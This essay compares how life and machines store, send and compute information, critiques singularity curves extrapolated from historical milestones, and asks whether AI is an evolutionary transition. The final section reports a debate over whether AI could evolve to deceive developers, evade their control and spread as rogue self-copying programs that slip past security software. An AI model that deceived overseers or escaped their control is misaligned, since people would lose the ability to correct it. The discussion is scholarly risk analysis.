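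## What changed when computation moved outside brains?

A computer carries out the steps of a computation by itself, so it can act on the information it stores. Earlier tools relied on people to do this. A scribe with a table of products on a clay tablet had to find the right row, and a person using an abacus has to move every bead. Printing made books cheap, but people still had to read them to use the information.

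Hilbert and López (2012) distinguish three operations in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*: storage moves information through time, communication moves it through space, and computation transforms it according to instructions. Writing and printing greatly improved storage and communication, but until the twentieth century almost all computation took place in brains, with a few exceptions such as mechanical calculators.

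In 1948 a machine in Manchester ran the first program held in its own electronic memory, and computers have kept instructions and data in the same kind of memory ever since. People can therefore copy and send a program like any other text, and a machine can also carry out its instructions. Someone who cannot do long division can run a program that does. Gillings and colleagues call this the expression of digital code, by analogy with a cell that reads a gene and builds a protein. Their 2016 examples include algorithms that set prices, choose what people see online and assign tasks to workers.

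Programs also need more accurate copying than prose. A reader can usually work out what a misprinted word should be, but a processor executes a wrong instruction as written. Shannon proved in 1948 that redundancy can make errors arbitrarily rare, provided information is sent at a rate below the channel's capacity. Gillings and colleagues put the error rate of digital copying between one in a million and one in 10¹⁷. At the lower rate, Eigen's formula with σ = 10 would allow a sequence of about 2 × 10¹⁷ bits, far longer than any program.

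### Twenty-one years of measurements

Hilbert and López made an inventory of 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to mobile phones, for the years 1986 to 2007. They first published it as *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) and revised some of the figures a year later. The table shows the revised growth rates.

| Operation | Level in 2007 | Growth per year | Growth from 1986 to 2007 |
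|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3.1 × 10²⁰ bytes | 25% | About 120-fold |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10²¹ bytes a year | 7% | About 4-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes a year | 28% | About 180-fold |
| Computing on general-purpose machines | 6 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second | 61% | About 20,000-fold |
| Computing on specialised chips | 1.9 × 10²⁰ instructions a second | 86% | About 440,000-fold |

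Computing grew far faster than storage or communication. Hilbert told Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* that he thought the period was more of a computation revolution, though people think of it as a communication revolution because they notice phones and the internet. Most of the computing went on out of sight, in specialised chips inside cars, household appliances and, above all, graphics cards. General-purpose machines, such as personal computers, had 41 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 1986 and only 3 per cent in 2007.

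These figures measure capacity rather than content. Hilbert and López could not know how full the world's disks were, so they counted all the space. They allowed for repetition within a file by measuring everything as if its owner had used the best compression software of 2007, but they counted every copy of the file. Counting every copy greatly raises the total for television. They cite an estimate that the world's stations made 69 petabytes (69 × 10¹⁵ bytes) of original programmes in 2002, and they estimate that television sets displayed about 1.1 million petabytes in 2000, some 16,000 times as much. General-purpose computers were also idle most of the time, as people used them for only 6 to 9 per cent of the hours they could have run.

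### Twenty million chips

Graphics chips proved well suited to AI, and AI chips are now the fastest-growing part of the world's computing that anyone tracks closely. *Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. One H100-equivalent is hardware that can do as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 AI chip, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ by Nvidia's specification. The total is therefore about 4 × 10²² operations a second, some 200 times the instructions per second of all the machines in the 2007 inventory. However, an 8-bit operation is often less work than an instruction.

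The total is an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent ranges for individual chips span about a factor of two. The total counts chips on delivery, even if they are not yet switched on, and leaves out the smaller manufacturers.

Epoch AI found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with 1.6-fold a year for general-purpose computing in Hilbert and López's data. Growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it still doubles about every nine months.

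Operations per second do not measure how much useful work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that demand for tokens (words or parts of words) was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold.

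Gillings and colleagues cite estimates that the connections in one human brain carry 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ signals a second. If a signal counts as one instruction, the general-purpose computers of 2007 equalled between 60 and 6,000 human brains. If it counts as one 8-bit operation, the AI chips of 2026 equal between 400,000 and 40 million. Gillings and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machines had "matched the rates at which living things process information", but their evidence concerned only a single brain.

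Other ways of counting put life far ahead. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, multiplied the number of DNA bases on Earth by 30 a second, a typical speed for a cell reading a gene. They got about 10³⁹ operations a second, over 10¹⁶ times the figure for AI chips. They acknowledge that cells read only part of their DNA at any moment. The larger problem is that reading a base, passing a nerve signal and multiplying two small numbers are different operations, and nobody knows how to convert between them.

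### When would digital storage match DNA?

Storage looks easier to compare, since both DNA and disks hold bits. Gillings and colleagues assume that DNA stays constant and that digital storage grows from its 2014 total by a fraction *g* each year, so the two become equal after

*t* = ln(1.325 × 10³⁷ / 5 × 10²¹) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

The ratio is 2.65 × 10¹⁵, and its natural logarithm is 35.5. Dividing by 0.322, the natural logarithm of 1.38, gives their forecast of 110 years at 38 per cent annual growth. At the 25 per cent that Hilbert and López measured for storage, it would take about 160 years.

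The projected date depends much less on the starting figures than on the growth rate. Gillings and colleagues extrapolated their 2014 total from the 2007 inventory, but reaching it requires growth of nearly 50 per cent a year, well above the rates they quote. Even so, if the true total was only a quarter of theirs, the projection would lengthen only from 110 years to 114. Landenmark and colleagues estimate the amount of DNA at 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, plus or minus 3.6 × 10³⁷, and that range moves the date by less than four years.

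The forecast also depends on much denser storage. A large hard drive today holds about 30 terabytes and weighs about 700 grams, so the drives needed to hold 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh about four times as much as the Moon. Landenmark and colleagues calculate that the biosphere's DNA weighs only about 50 billion tonnes, so far denser storage is physically possible, but the forecast growth rate depends on engineers finding a way to build it.

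The biggest problem with the DNA figure is that it counts every copy of a genome as new information. Landenmark and colleagues multiplied an estimated 5 × 10³⁰ microbial cells by an average genome of 3.2 million bases, and did similar sums for other groups. About two-thirds of the total is in plants, where nearly every cell of a tree repeats the same genome. They explicitly treat every base pair as a unique piece of information, arguing that even clones interact with their surroundings in different ways and that a species dies out if its population falls too low. Those are good reasons to care about the copies, but they don't justify counting them as new content.

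If we count only one genome per species, however, digital storage holds far more data than DNA does. At two bits per base, an average microbial genome takes up 0.8 megabytes. Genomes for a trillion species of microbe, a number near the top of the published estimates, would take up 8 × 10¹⁷ bytes, and ten million species of plants and animals would add less than 2 per cent. The digital storage of 2014 was about 6,000 times larger. Even the storage of 1986, most of it on paper, film and tape, was about three times larger.

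Digital storage also contains many copies, which a fair comparison has to exclude. Hilbert and López cite a Berkeley team's estimate that the world produced 2 to 3 × 10¹⁸ bytes of new information in 1999. Their own figure for storage in 2000 is 5.4 × 10¹⁹ bytes, about twenty times as much. If only one byte in twenty was distinct in 2014, digital storage still held about 300 times as much distinct information as the trillion genomes. The genomes would hold more only if fewer than one byte in 6,000 was distinct.

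Counting only one genome per species may be too strict, however, because members of a species differ. At one copying error per billion bases, in the middle of the range Gillings and colleagues give for DNA, about one microbe in 300 has a new mutation from its latest division. Recording where a mutation is and what changed takes about three bytes, so a record of the new mutations in all 5 × 10³⁰ cells would need about 5 × 10²⁸ bytes, ten million times the digital total of 2014.

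| What counts as biological information | Bytes | Compared with digital storage in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy in every cell | 1.3 × 10³⁷ | Digital catches up in 110 years at 38% growth |
| Every microbe's latest mutations | 5 × 10²⁸ | Digital catches up in 50 years at 38% growth |
| One full genome for each living person | 10¹⁹ | Digital already 500 times larger |
| One genome per species, with a trillion microbial species | 8 × 10¹⁷ | Digital already 6,000 times larger |

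Most of those new mutations do nothing useful or disappear within a few generations, so a record of them would be mostly noise. Much digital data is also mostly noise. A minute of high-definition video from a phone takes up about as much space as a hundred bacterial genomes, and part of that is random flicker from the camera's sensor. Comparing useful information would require measuring something like the functional or semantic information in both DNA and digital data, which nobody has done. The forecast of 110 years therefore reflects the total amount of DNA, which is a poor guide to how much useful information life has accumulated.

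### Microbes against the internet

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared how fast living things and machines send information. They considered only microbes, which signal to each other with molecules, and multiplied four numbers:

I = N × k × f × S.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N, microbes in biofilms (layers of closely packed cells) | 7 × 10²⁹ | Estimates of cell numbers, with 60% assumed to live in biofilms |
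| k, neighbours each one can signal to | 6 | The number of nearest neighbours in a flat, tightly packed layer |
| f, share signalling at any moment | 0.004 | 40% assumed active, each signalling 1% of the time |
| S, bits per second between two cells | 0.0001 | An experiment with engineered *E. coli* |

The result for microbes is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits a second. For technology they used consumer internet traffic, which the network company Cisco put at 1.5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2017, or 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits a second. They assumed that traffic would keep growing by 26 per cent a year, Cisco's projection for 2017 to 2022. At that rate, the microbial figure was still about nine orders of magnitude higher in 2022, and internet traffic would overtake it around 2113.

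The first two inputs are reasonably firm, but the last two are close to guesses. Lingam and colleagues found no reliable figures for how many cells are signalling at once, especially deep underground, where little research has been done. For S they chose the lower of the rates they found; other work on *E. coli* gave about 0.01 bits a second. A hundredfold error in either input would move the crossing by about 20 years. The growth rate matters as much. At 20 per cent a year instead of 26, the crossing would come around 2139, and Lingam and colleagues call the assumption of sustained growth "equivocal".

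Lingam and colleagues left out plants and animals because microbes outnumber all other cells by about a thousand to one. But nerve cells signal much faster than microbes. If each of the roughly 10¹⁴ connections in a human brain carried one bit a second, 8 billion brains would transmit 8 × 10²³ bits a second, about half the total for microbes. One bit a second is another guess, but the estimate shows why the researchers are right to call their figure for the biosphere a lower bound.

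The count of technology is also incomplete, because it leaves out signals between neighbouring chips, while the count for life includes signals between neighbouring microbes. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other chips in the same server. If all 20.2 million H100-equivalents could do the same, their combined capacity would be about 1.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second, only four orders of magnitude below the microbes. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would close the gap in about ten years. This compares the chips' maximum capacity with the microbes' estimated use, so it is no better as a forecast than 2113. The date depends mostly on which signals one counts.

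Lingam and colleagues also applied their formula to human conversation. They assumed that 8 billion people each talk for a few hours a day, to an average of ten listeners, at 39 bits a second, and got a total of about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second. The figure for microbes is about five trillion times larger, yet people used conversation to organise farms, cities and armies. If such a small flow could change the planet that much, there is no reason to expect anything special in the year when machines overtake microbes.

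## Do the dates of past transitions form a curve that can be extended?

Some forecasts of the next transition use only the dates of earlier ones. The forecaster lists milestones in the history of life and technology, calculates the time from each one to the next, and plots that gap against the milestone's age. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step of the same length along an axis represents multiplying the number of years by the same factor.

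One widely used list dates the first multicellular life to 1 billion years ago. The Cambrian explosion of animal forms and the spread of life onto land follow 570 million years later. Writing appears 4,907 years ago, and Greek democracy and Buddhism 2,470 years after that. The steam engine appears 225 years ago, and radio, cars and aeroplanes 125 years after that. In each case the gap to the next milestone is a little over half the earlier milestone's age, so plotting gap against age gives points close to a straight line. If the pattern continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing within a few decades.

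### Kurzweil, Modis and Panov

Kurzweil made these charts famous in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he plotted 15 lists of milestones together. He forecast a "singularity" for 2045, a transformation so profound that it is hard to predict what would follow.

His data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) collected 13 lists containing 302 dates in total. The sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Modis himself. Modis sorted the dates into time intervals that grew longer the further back they went, and chose each interval to contain one cluster of dates. He derived 28 "canonical" milestones from the clusters, starting with the Big Bang.

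Modis then used the gaps between milestones to calculate complexity, without measuring any organism or machine. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all the milestones were equally important. A shorter gap therefore implies that the milestone added more complexity. The gap after his Cambrian milestone was 220 million years. The gap after the internet was 28 years, if the next milestone was AI, which he now dates to 2023. By his definition, the internet added about eight million times as much complexity as the Cambrian explosion.

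In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that one equation fits both lists:

y = C / (t* − t).

Here *y* is the number of milestones per year, *t* is the date, and *t\** is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. For Modis's list, *C* is 2.054 and *t\** is 2029. For Panov's, they are 1.886 and 2027. With Modis's values, the equation gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and one per millennium in AD 29.

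Korotayev points out that the curve is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. The difference matters because exponential growth never becomes infinite. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and that the twentieth century amounted to only twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. With that doubling time, the next twenty years' worth of progress would take 12.5 years, and the three after that would take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* starts from Kurzweil's rounded figures of 14 and 7 years and keeps halving the interval, until after some 27 years the next step takes about eight hours. This is a fair objection to the hyperbolic curve, but the steps don't shrink that fast if the rate of progress doubles every ten years.

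### Why almost any list gives a straight line

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, explains the line without any acceleration in history. Suppose someone wants a timeline that covers billions of years but also includes events their readers remember. An ordinary scale would squeeze all of human history into a dot, so they use a logarithmic one and spread their milestones evenly along it:

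| Age of milestone in years | Gap to the next milestone in years |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

The gap is always 90 per cent of the age, so the points form a perfect line whatever the events were. More generally, if each milestone is *r* times as old as the next, the gap after a milestone of age *x* is *x*(1 − 1/*r*). The rate is one divided by the gap, or

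y = [r / (r − 1)] / x.

This is Korotayev's equation, with C = *r*/(*r* − 1) and the present as *t\**. If each milestone is twice as old as the next, *r* is 2 and C is also 2. The version of Modis's list that Korotayev used has 27 milestones, from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago, so on average each is about 2.3 times as old as the next.

List makers also tend to remember recent events in finer detail. Someone in 1600, to use the post's example, would have found as many momentous events in the previous hundred years as we find in the twentieth century. A modern list maker might reduce all of them to "the Reformation", but would list radio, flight, nuclear weapons and the internet separately. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, likewise asks whether the apparent acceleration results from how people allocate memory to the past. Modis's method makes the problem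 worse because it uses longer buckets for older periods, which tends to produce milestones that are further apart the older they are.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for both lists, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the gaps in Modis's list range from 45 years to 6 billion years, and over such a wide range R² would still be about 0.98 if the typical gap missed the line by a factor of two.

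Korotayev has since conceded part of this. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, published in the Journal of Big History (2024), he applied the same method to the early universe, from the first instants after the Big Bang to the later generations of stars. The fit was even better, with an R² of 0.999996, which he considered too good. Each event in that series happened so long after the previous one that the gap between them almost equals the event's date, counted from the Big Bang. The curve therefore follows from how he defined the rate, "independent of the data", and he calls it a poor test.

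The concession applies only partly to life on Earth. In Modis's list, the gaps vary from 34 to 90 per cent of the milestone's age, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine them. Milestones spaced evenly in ordinary time would not lie on the line. The listed milestones get closer together towards the present, but we can't tell from the chart whether this reflects history or the choices of the people who made the lists.

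The singularity date is even less well supported. Moving *t\** by twenty years changes the distance to an event 10,000 years ago by only 0.2 per cent, so nearly all the information about the date comes from the last few milestones. Those are also the milestones that list makers choose to bring the story up to the present. As Kelly argues in The Technium, any chart of this kind will show a singularity now. Modis also fitted a list of 13 transitions by Richard Coren, who measured the ages of printing and computing back from 2140, and the fit was nearly perfect too.

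Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity should already be "right on our doorstep", not forty years away. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the charts show only that there has been acceleration. He thinks a trend can be extended only if it is exponential on an ordinary time axis and one has checked that nothing will stop it. His forecast therefore depends on the growth of computing power. He estimated that simulating a human brain would take at most 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected computers to be billions of times more powerful than that by the 2040s.

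### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil presented his 15 lists of milestones as independent, which would make their agreement some evidence for the curve, but Modis (2006) objected in *The Singularity Myth* that they were not. The biochemist Paul Boyer had given Modis a list without dates, and Modis had filled them in. Modis's own list was strongly influenced by the others, and another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of 13 of the others. Most of the lists covered only part of the timeline, and apart from Modis's own, only Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century. The most recent milestones, which largely determine the singularity date, therefore depend mainly on Modis's choices.

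Korotayev has a better case for Modis and Panov, who did not know of each other's work. Modis used none of the 30 works cited in Panov's original Russian paper. Their lists also differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw how similar their equations were.

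This rules out copying, but the two lists could still reflect the same standard history. Both include the end of the dinosaurs, stone tools, fire, farming, writing and printing. Many of Panov's revolutions are also the boundaries of standard geological and archaeological periods. Scholars divide the recent past into shorter periods partly because more evidence survives from it, so milestones based on those periods will be closer together toward the present.

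The differences between the lists don't help Korotayev much either. If two people disagree about which events mattered but space them in the same way, the logarithmic habit is a good explanation for the shared spacing. It also explains all three similarities in the equations. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale makes the rate proportional to 1/*x*. It also puts C between 1 and 2 if each milestone is at most half as old as the one before, though C can come out slightly above 2 because real lists are uneven. Finally, a list that ends in the present gives a date near the present.

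Other writers have found different regular sequences. According to the introduction to the Journal of Big History issue containing Korotayev's paper, Nick Hoggard proposes a sequence with a scaling factor of about 4.67, while Sergey Grinchenko uses about 15. The editors conclude that the field needs better criteria for judging such sequences. Such different scaling factors would be less surprising if each writer had some freedom in choosing events than if history followed one law.

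### Modis's bell curve

Modis uses the same kind of data to argue that change is about to slow down. He believes all natural growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes progress on this curve as proportional to both the complexity already reached and the share still to be discovered. Progress speeds up at first because there is more to build on, then slows as less remains to be found. If total complexity follows an S-curve, the amount added by each milestone follows a bell-shaped one.

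In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to his milestones, a bell curve and one he called exponential. In the exponential version, each gap between milestones was a little less than half the one before, so the milestones would have run out within 26 years. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30, but neither figure is low enough to rule out its model. He later wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

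Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the analysis with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The bell curve fits with an R² of 0.98 and peaks around the present. He expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and thinks it will add less complexity than AI.

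The evidence for a peak in the growth of complexity is thin. From the industrial revolution onwards, the gaps between Modis's transitions are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, which looks more like continued acceleration than a slowdown. The fitted curve levels off because its gaps never get shorter than about 27 years, and only the last of the real gaps comes close to that limit. That last gap depends on dating AI to 2023. Had Modis chosen 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the gap would have been 17 years and the peak would probably have moved into the future. He has already changed his date for the peak. In 2002 he wrote that complexity had grown fastest around 1990, but *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) puts the maximum "around our times".

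Modis supports the bell shape with the example of cream in coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream lies on top and when it has fully mixed in, but not while the two are swirling together. He compares human society to the half-mixed cup. The comparison is weak because nothing from outside keeps stirring the coffee or separating the cream. The Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun and radiates heat into space, so society need not run down on any timescale that matters here. Modis also says that the relationship he draws between complexity and entropy does not hold rigorously in all cases.

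Korotayev also expects a slowdown, although his equation goes to infinity at *t\**. He takes this to mean that the old trend must break around that time, just as world population stopped following a similar curve in the early 1970s.

### How the predictions turned out

Both Modis and Kurzweil gave dates that we can now check.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential version: three more milestones | 2008, 2015 and 2018 | Modis saw none |
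| Modis's logistic version: the next milestone | 2033 or 2038 | Modis now dates it to 2023 |
| Kurzweil: progress equal to the whole twentieth century, twice over | About 2014 and 2021 | Modis lists no milestone between 1995 and 2023 |
| Kurzweil: the working principles of the brain's several hundred regions | About 2026 | Not achieved |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Still to come |

The logistic version has two dates because Modis first counted from 2000 and later from 1995, his date for the internet. Counting from 1995, the exponential version predicted that all the remaining milestones, not just three, would arrive by about 2020, so it has clearly failed by his own standard. The logistic version predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential version 13. The actual gap was 28 years, so the logistic version was closer but still a decade out.

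The comparison also depends on what counts as a milestone, and Modis changed his mind about that. In an update of his 2002 paper, he suggested that AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together form the 2033 milestone. In the 2026 paper, AI alone is the 2023 milestone, and nanotechnology and bioengineering belong to the one expected in 2050. Forecasts will rarely be far wrong if the forecaster can divide or combine events after they happen.

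The same freedom could be used to defend the curve that Modis rejects. If the internet was the last milestone, Korotayev's equation for Modis's list puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. A supporter of the curve could easily find an advance in AI for each of those dates. Without a rule for deciding which advances count, neither the supporter nor Modis can show that the other is mistaken.

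Kurzweil's forecasts about computing are easier to check. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can already exceed his 10¹⁶ calculations a second, if an 8-bit operation counts as a calculation. His forecast about the brain failed, but AI advanced anyway, mostly by training large neural networks on data. He had allowed for this in 2006, when he wrote that studying the brain was only one source of ideas for intelligent programs. Both results concern trends in computing, and neither supports a law that extends back to the first cells.

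### A line back to before the Earth

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) avoids one weakness of the milestone lists by measuring complexity at each date, using the length of an organism's functional DNA, without repeats. Its graph has five points, for prokaryotes, eukaryotes, worms, fish and mammals, each plotted at the date when the group appeared. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that complexity by this measure grew exponentially, doubling about every 376 million years.

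They then extended the line backwards to a single base pair and reached a date of 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and arrived here later. A bacterial genome of 500,000 base pairs is about 19 doublings away from one base pair, which take 7.1 billion years at the rate given by the line. Starting from a molecule of 100 bases would make the origin only 2.5 billion years more recent, which is still before the Earth formed.

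The result depends heavily on the choice of genomes. The five points follow the lineages whose genomes grew most and omit the many that changed little. Sharov and Gordon themselves calculate that bacterial genomes doubled only every 756 million years, even when they use the largest known bacterial genome. At that rate, 19 doublings take 14.3 billion years. If bacteria already existed 3.5 billion years ago, life would have begun 17.8 billion years ago, about 4 billion years before the Big Bang.

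The points are also based on the DNA of living species, which stands in for that of ancestors that lived hundreds of millions or billions of years ago. Moody and colleagues estimate that the last universal common ancestor lived some 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases. That is five times the figure for bacteria, and the date is much earlier than that of the first bacterial fossils. Sharov and Gordon rightly reject total DNA as a measure of complexity, since it would rank an onion above a human, but any other measure requires a judgement about which DNA is functional.

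Unlike the milestone curves, this one has a mechanism. A gene that improves copying helps all the other genes, duplicated genes supply material for new ones, and a larger genome creates more roles for genes to fill. These are good reasons to expect growth to lead to more growth in cells that already have genomes, but they hardly apply to the time before cells. The line covers about 6 billion years of that time, far more than the 3.5 billion years for which there are data. Some biologists have suggested that early evolution was much faster because there was little competition. Sharov and Gordon reply that it was probably slower, because the first living things lacked a developed metabolism and accurate copying.

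Eigen's error threshold suggests that early genomes may have grown in bursts as copying improved, so neither a constant rate nor a uniformly slow start is likely. Sharov and Gordon also cite an estimate, based on another measure of complexity, that puts the origin of life 5 to 6 billion years ago. The two measures disagree by about 4 billion years, and the choice of lineage can move the estimated origin to before the Big Bang. It is therefore more reasonable to conclude that genomes grew at a different rate early on than to conclude that life is older than the Earth.

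### Extending a curve without a mechanism

The latest steps probably did come much closer together than the earliest, as milestone curves show, and no plausible change to the lists of milestones would reverse that. The precise law of the curve and the date extrapolated from it are doubtful.

Older lists of transitions could help show whether the acceleration is real or comes from the habits of list makers. If the rate of change really is heading towards infinity around 2029, a list compiled in 1900 should give about the same year. If the curve comes from the way people space their timelines, the list should give a year near 1900. Encyclopaedias and world histories from that time would supply the material. The lists that Modis and Panov used all come from roughly the past half-century, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

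Even if the acceleration is real, we cannot infer from the dates whether it will continue, because the first half of an S-curve looks much like unlimited growth. Growth that has followed an S-curve may also depart from it later. In 2006 Modis used American oil production as a model case, since the total extracted had followed a logistic curve extremely closely. Annual output had peaked in 1970 and fallen by almost half. Then fracking opened up rock that had not been worth drilling, and by 2018 output had passed the old peak. The curve could not have predicted this, because it described only the oil that people could reach with the old methods.

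A forecaster therefore needs to identify what sets the pace and whether it can keep growing. The 2006 blog post suggests that milestones crowd together over the past two thousand years because population growth meant more people making discoveries. Modis considers a similar explanation because, on his figures, population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity, but he does not claim that this proves causation. If the number of people making discoveries does set the pace, that number would be more useful to a forecaster than the dates of ancient transitions such as the Cambrian explosion.

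## Is AI a transition of the same kind as the earlier ones?

Biologists' criteria for the earlier transitions might show whether AI is a transition of the same kind, but dates cannot. Applying the criteria to AI means finding out what one system passes on to the next and how accurately, where new variants come from, what determines which variants spread, and whether anything new has begun to reproduce as a unit.

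### What one AI system passes on to the next

Most current AI systems are built around a large neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and nearly everything the network has learned is stored in them. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, or 200 gigabytes. That is about 270 times the capacity of the human genome, though nobody knows how much useful content either holds.

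Copying the weights means copying a file. At the lowest error rate that Gillings and colleagues give for digital copying, one in 10¹⁷, only about one copy in 60,000 would contain a wrong bit. A network doesn't need this much accuracy, since developers often round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, usually with little loss of performance.

Heredity from one model to its successor is less direct. Developers may train the successor from scratch, with a new design that the old weights would not fit. The successor then inherits data, code, training methods and perhaps text that the older model wrote, but no weights. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes such systems as having "persistence without descent". The system has no offspring, and developers retain improvements by retraining and updating it. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which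 characteristics acquired during life pass to the next generation.

New AI variants come from retraining, merging the weights of different models, and changing the parts around the network, such as an agent's written instructions, stored memories and software tools. An agent may also have adapters, small sets of extra weights trained for a particular task. People can copy and recombine many of these parts separately, much as bacteria exchange genes. A programmer or a language model can often predict which change will help, so AI is a good example of what Glötzl calls targeted variation.

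### AI under breeders and AI in the wild

An AI model is a replicator in the same broad sense as a book or a variety of wheat, since people make more copies of the ones they prefer. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, argues that AI could become a more independent replicator and may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution in its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which it runs. In the paper's breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with wheat. In its ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and the variants that are best at spreading become the most common.

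Their evidence about the ecosystem scenario comes partly from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed there for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old parasites. Selfish behaviour can therefore evolve without intelligence or a programmer who intends it.

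Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and evade their control, whereas breeding cows for milk does not help the cows escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours variants that get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

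The strength of this effect depends on how often such variants arise. Suppose 1,000 rogue programs each make 20 copies and then stop running, and security software deletes 99 per cent of the copies. That leaves 200 programs after one round, 40 after two and 8 after three, so the programs die out after making a total of about 25,000 copies. But a variant that the software catches only 90 per cent of the time doubles in number every round, so the outcome depends on whether one appears among those 25,000 copies. Digital copying is so accurate that random errors would hardly ever produce such a variant, but an agent that rewrites its own code might.

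The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI resembles a domesticated animal and would become this kind of threat only if it went feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result on programming tasks. As agents improve, they can also get better at improving agents. But people chose the tests, so they still decide which agents have offspring.

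Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that many models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that no one was in charge of breeding dogs either. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards selfishness. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

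The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. The comparison with dogs is better, but human selection can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, came to look like rice because farmers pulled up the plants they recognised. Boudry points out that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which should make deception rarer. But if the companies miss some of it, they may also favour deception that is harder to detect. The grass reproduced on its own, but the same pressure exists when a company copies the models and keeps only those that pass its tests.

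In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress that such tests can reveal little. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. However, a flaw missed in a model is present in every exact copy, unlike a danger overlooked in a single dog.

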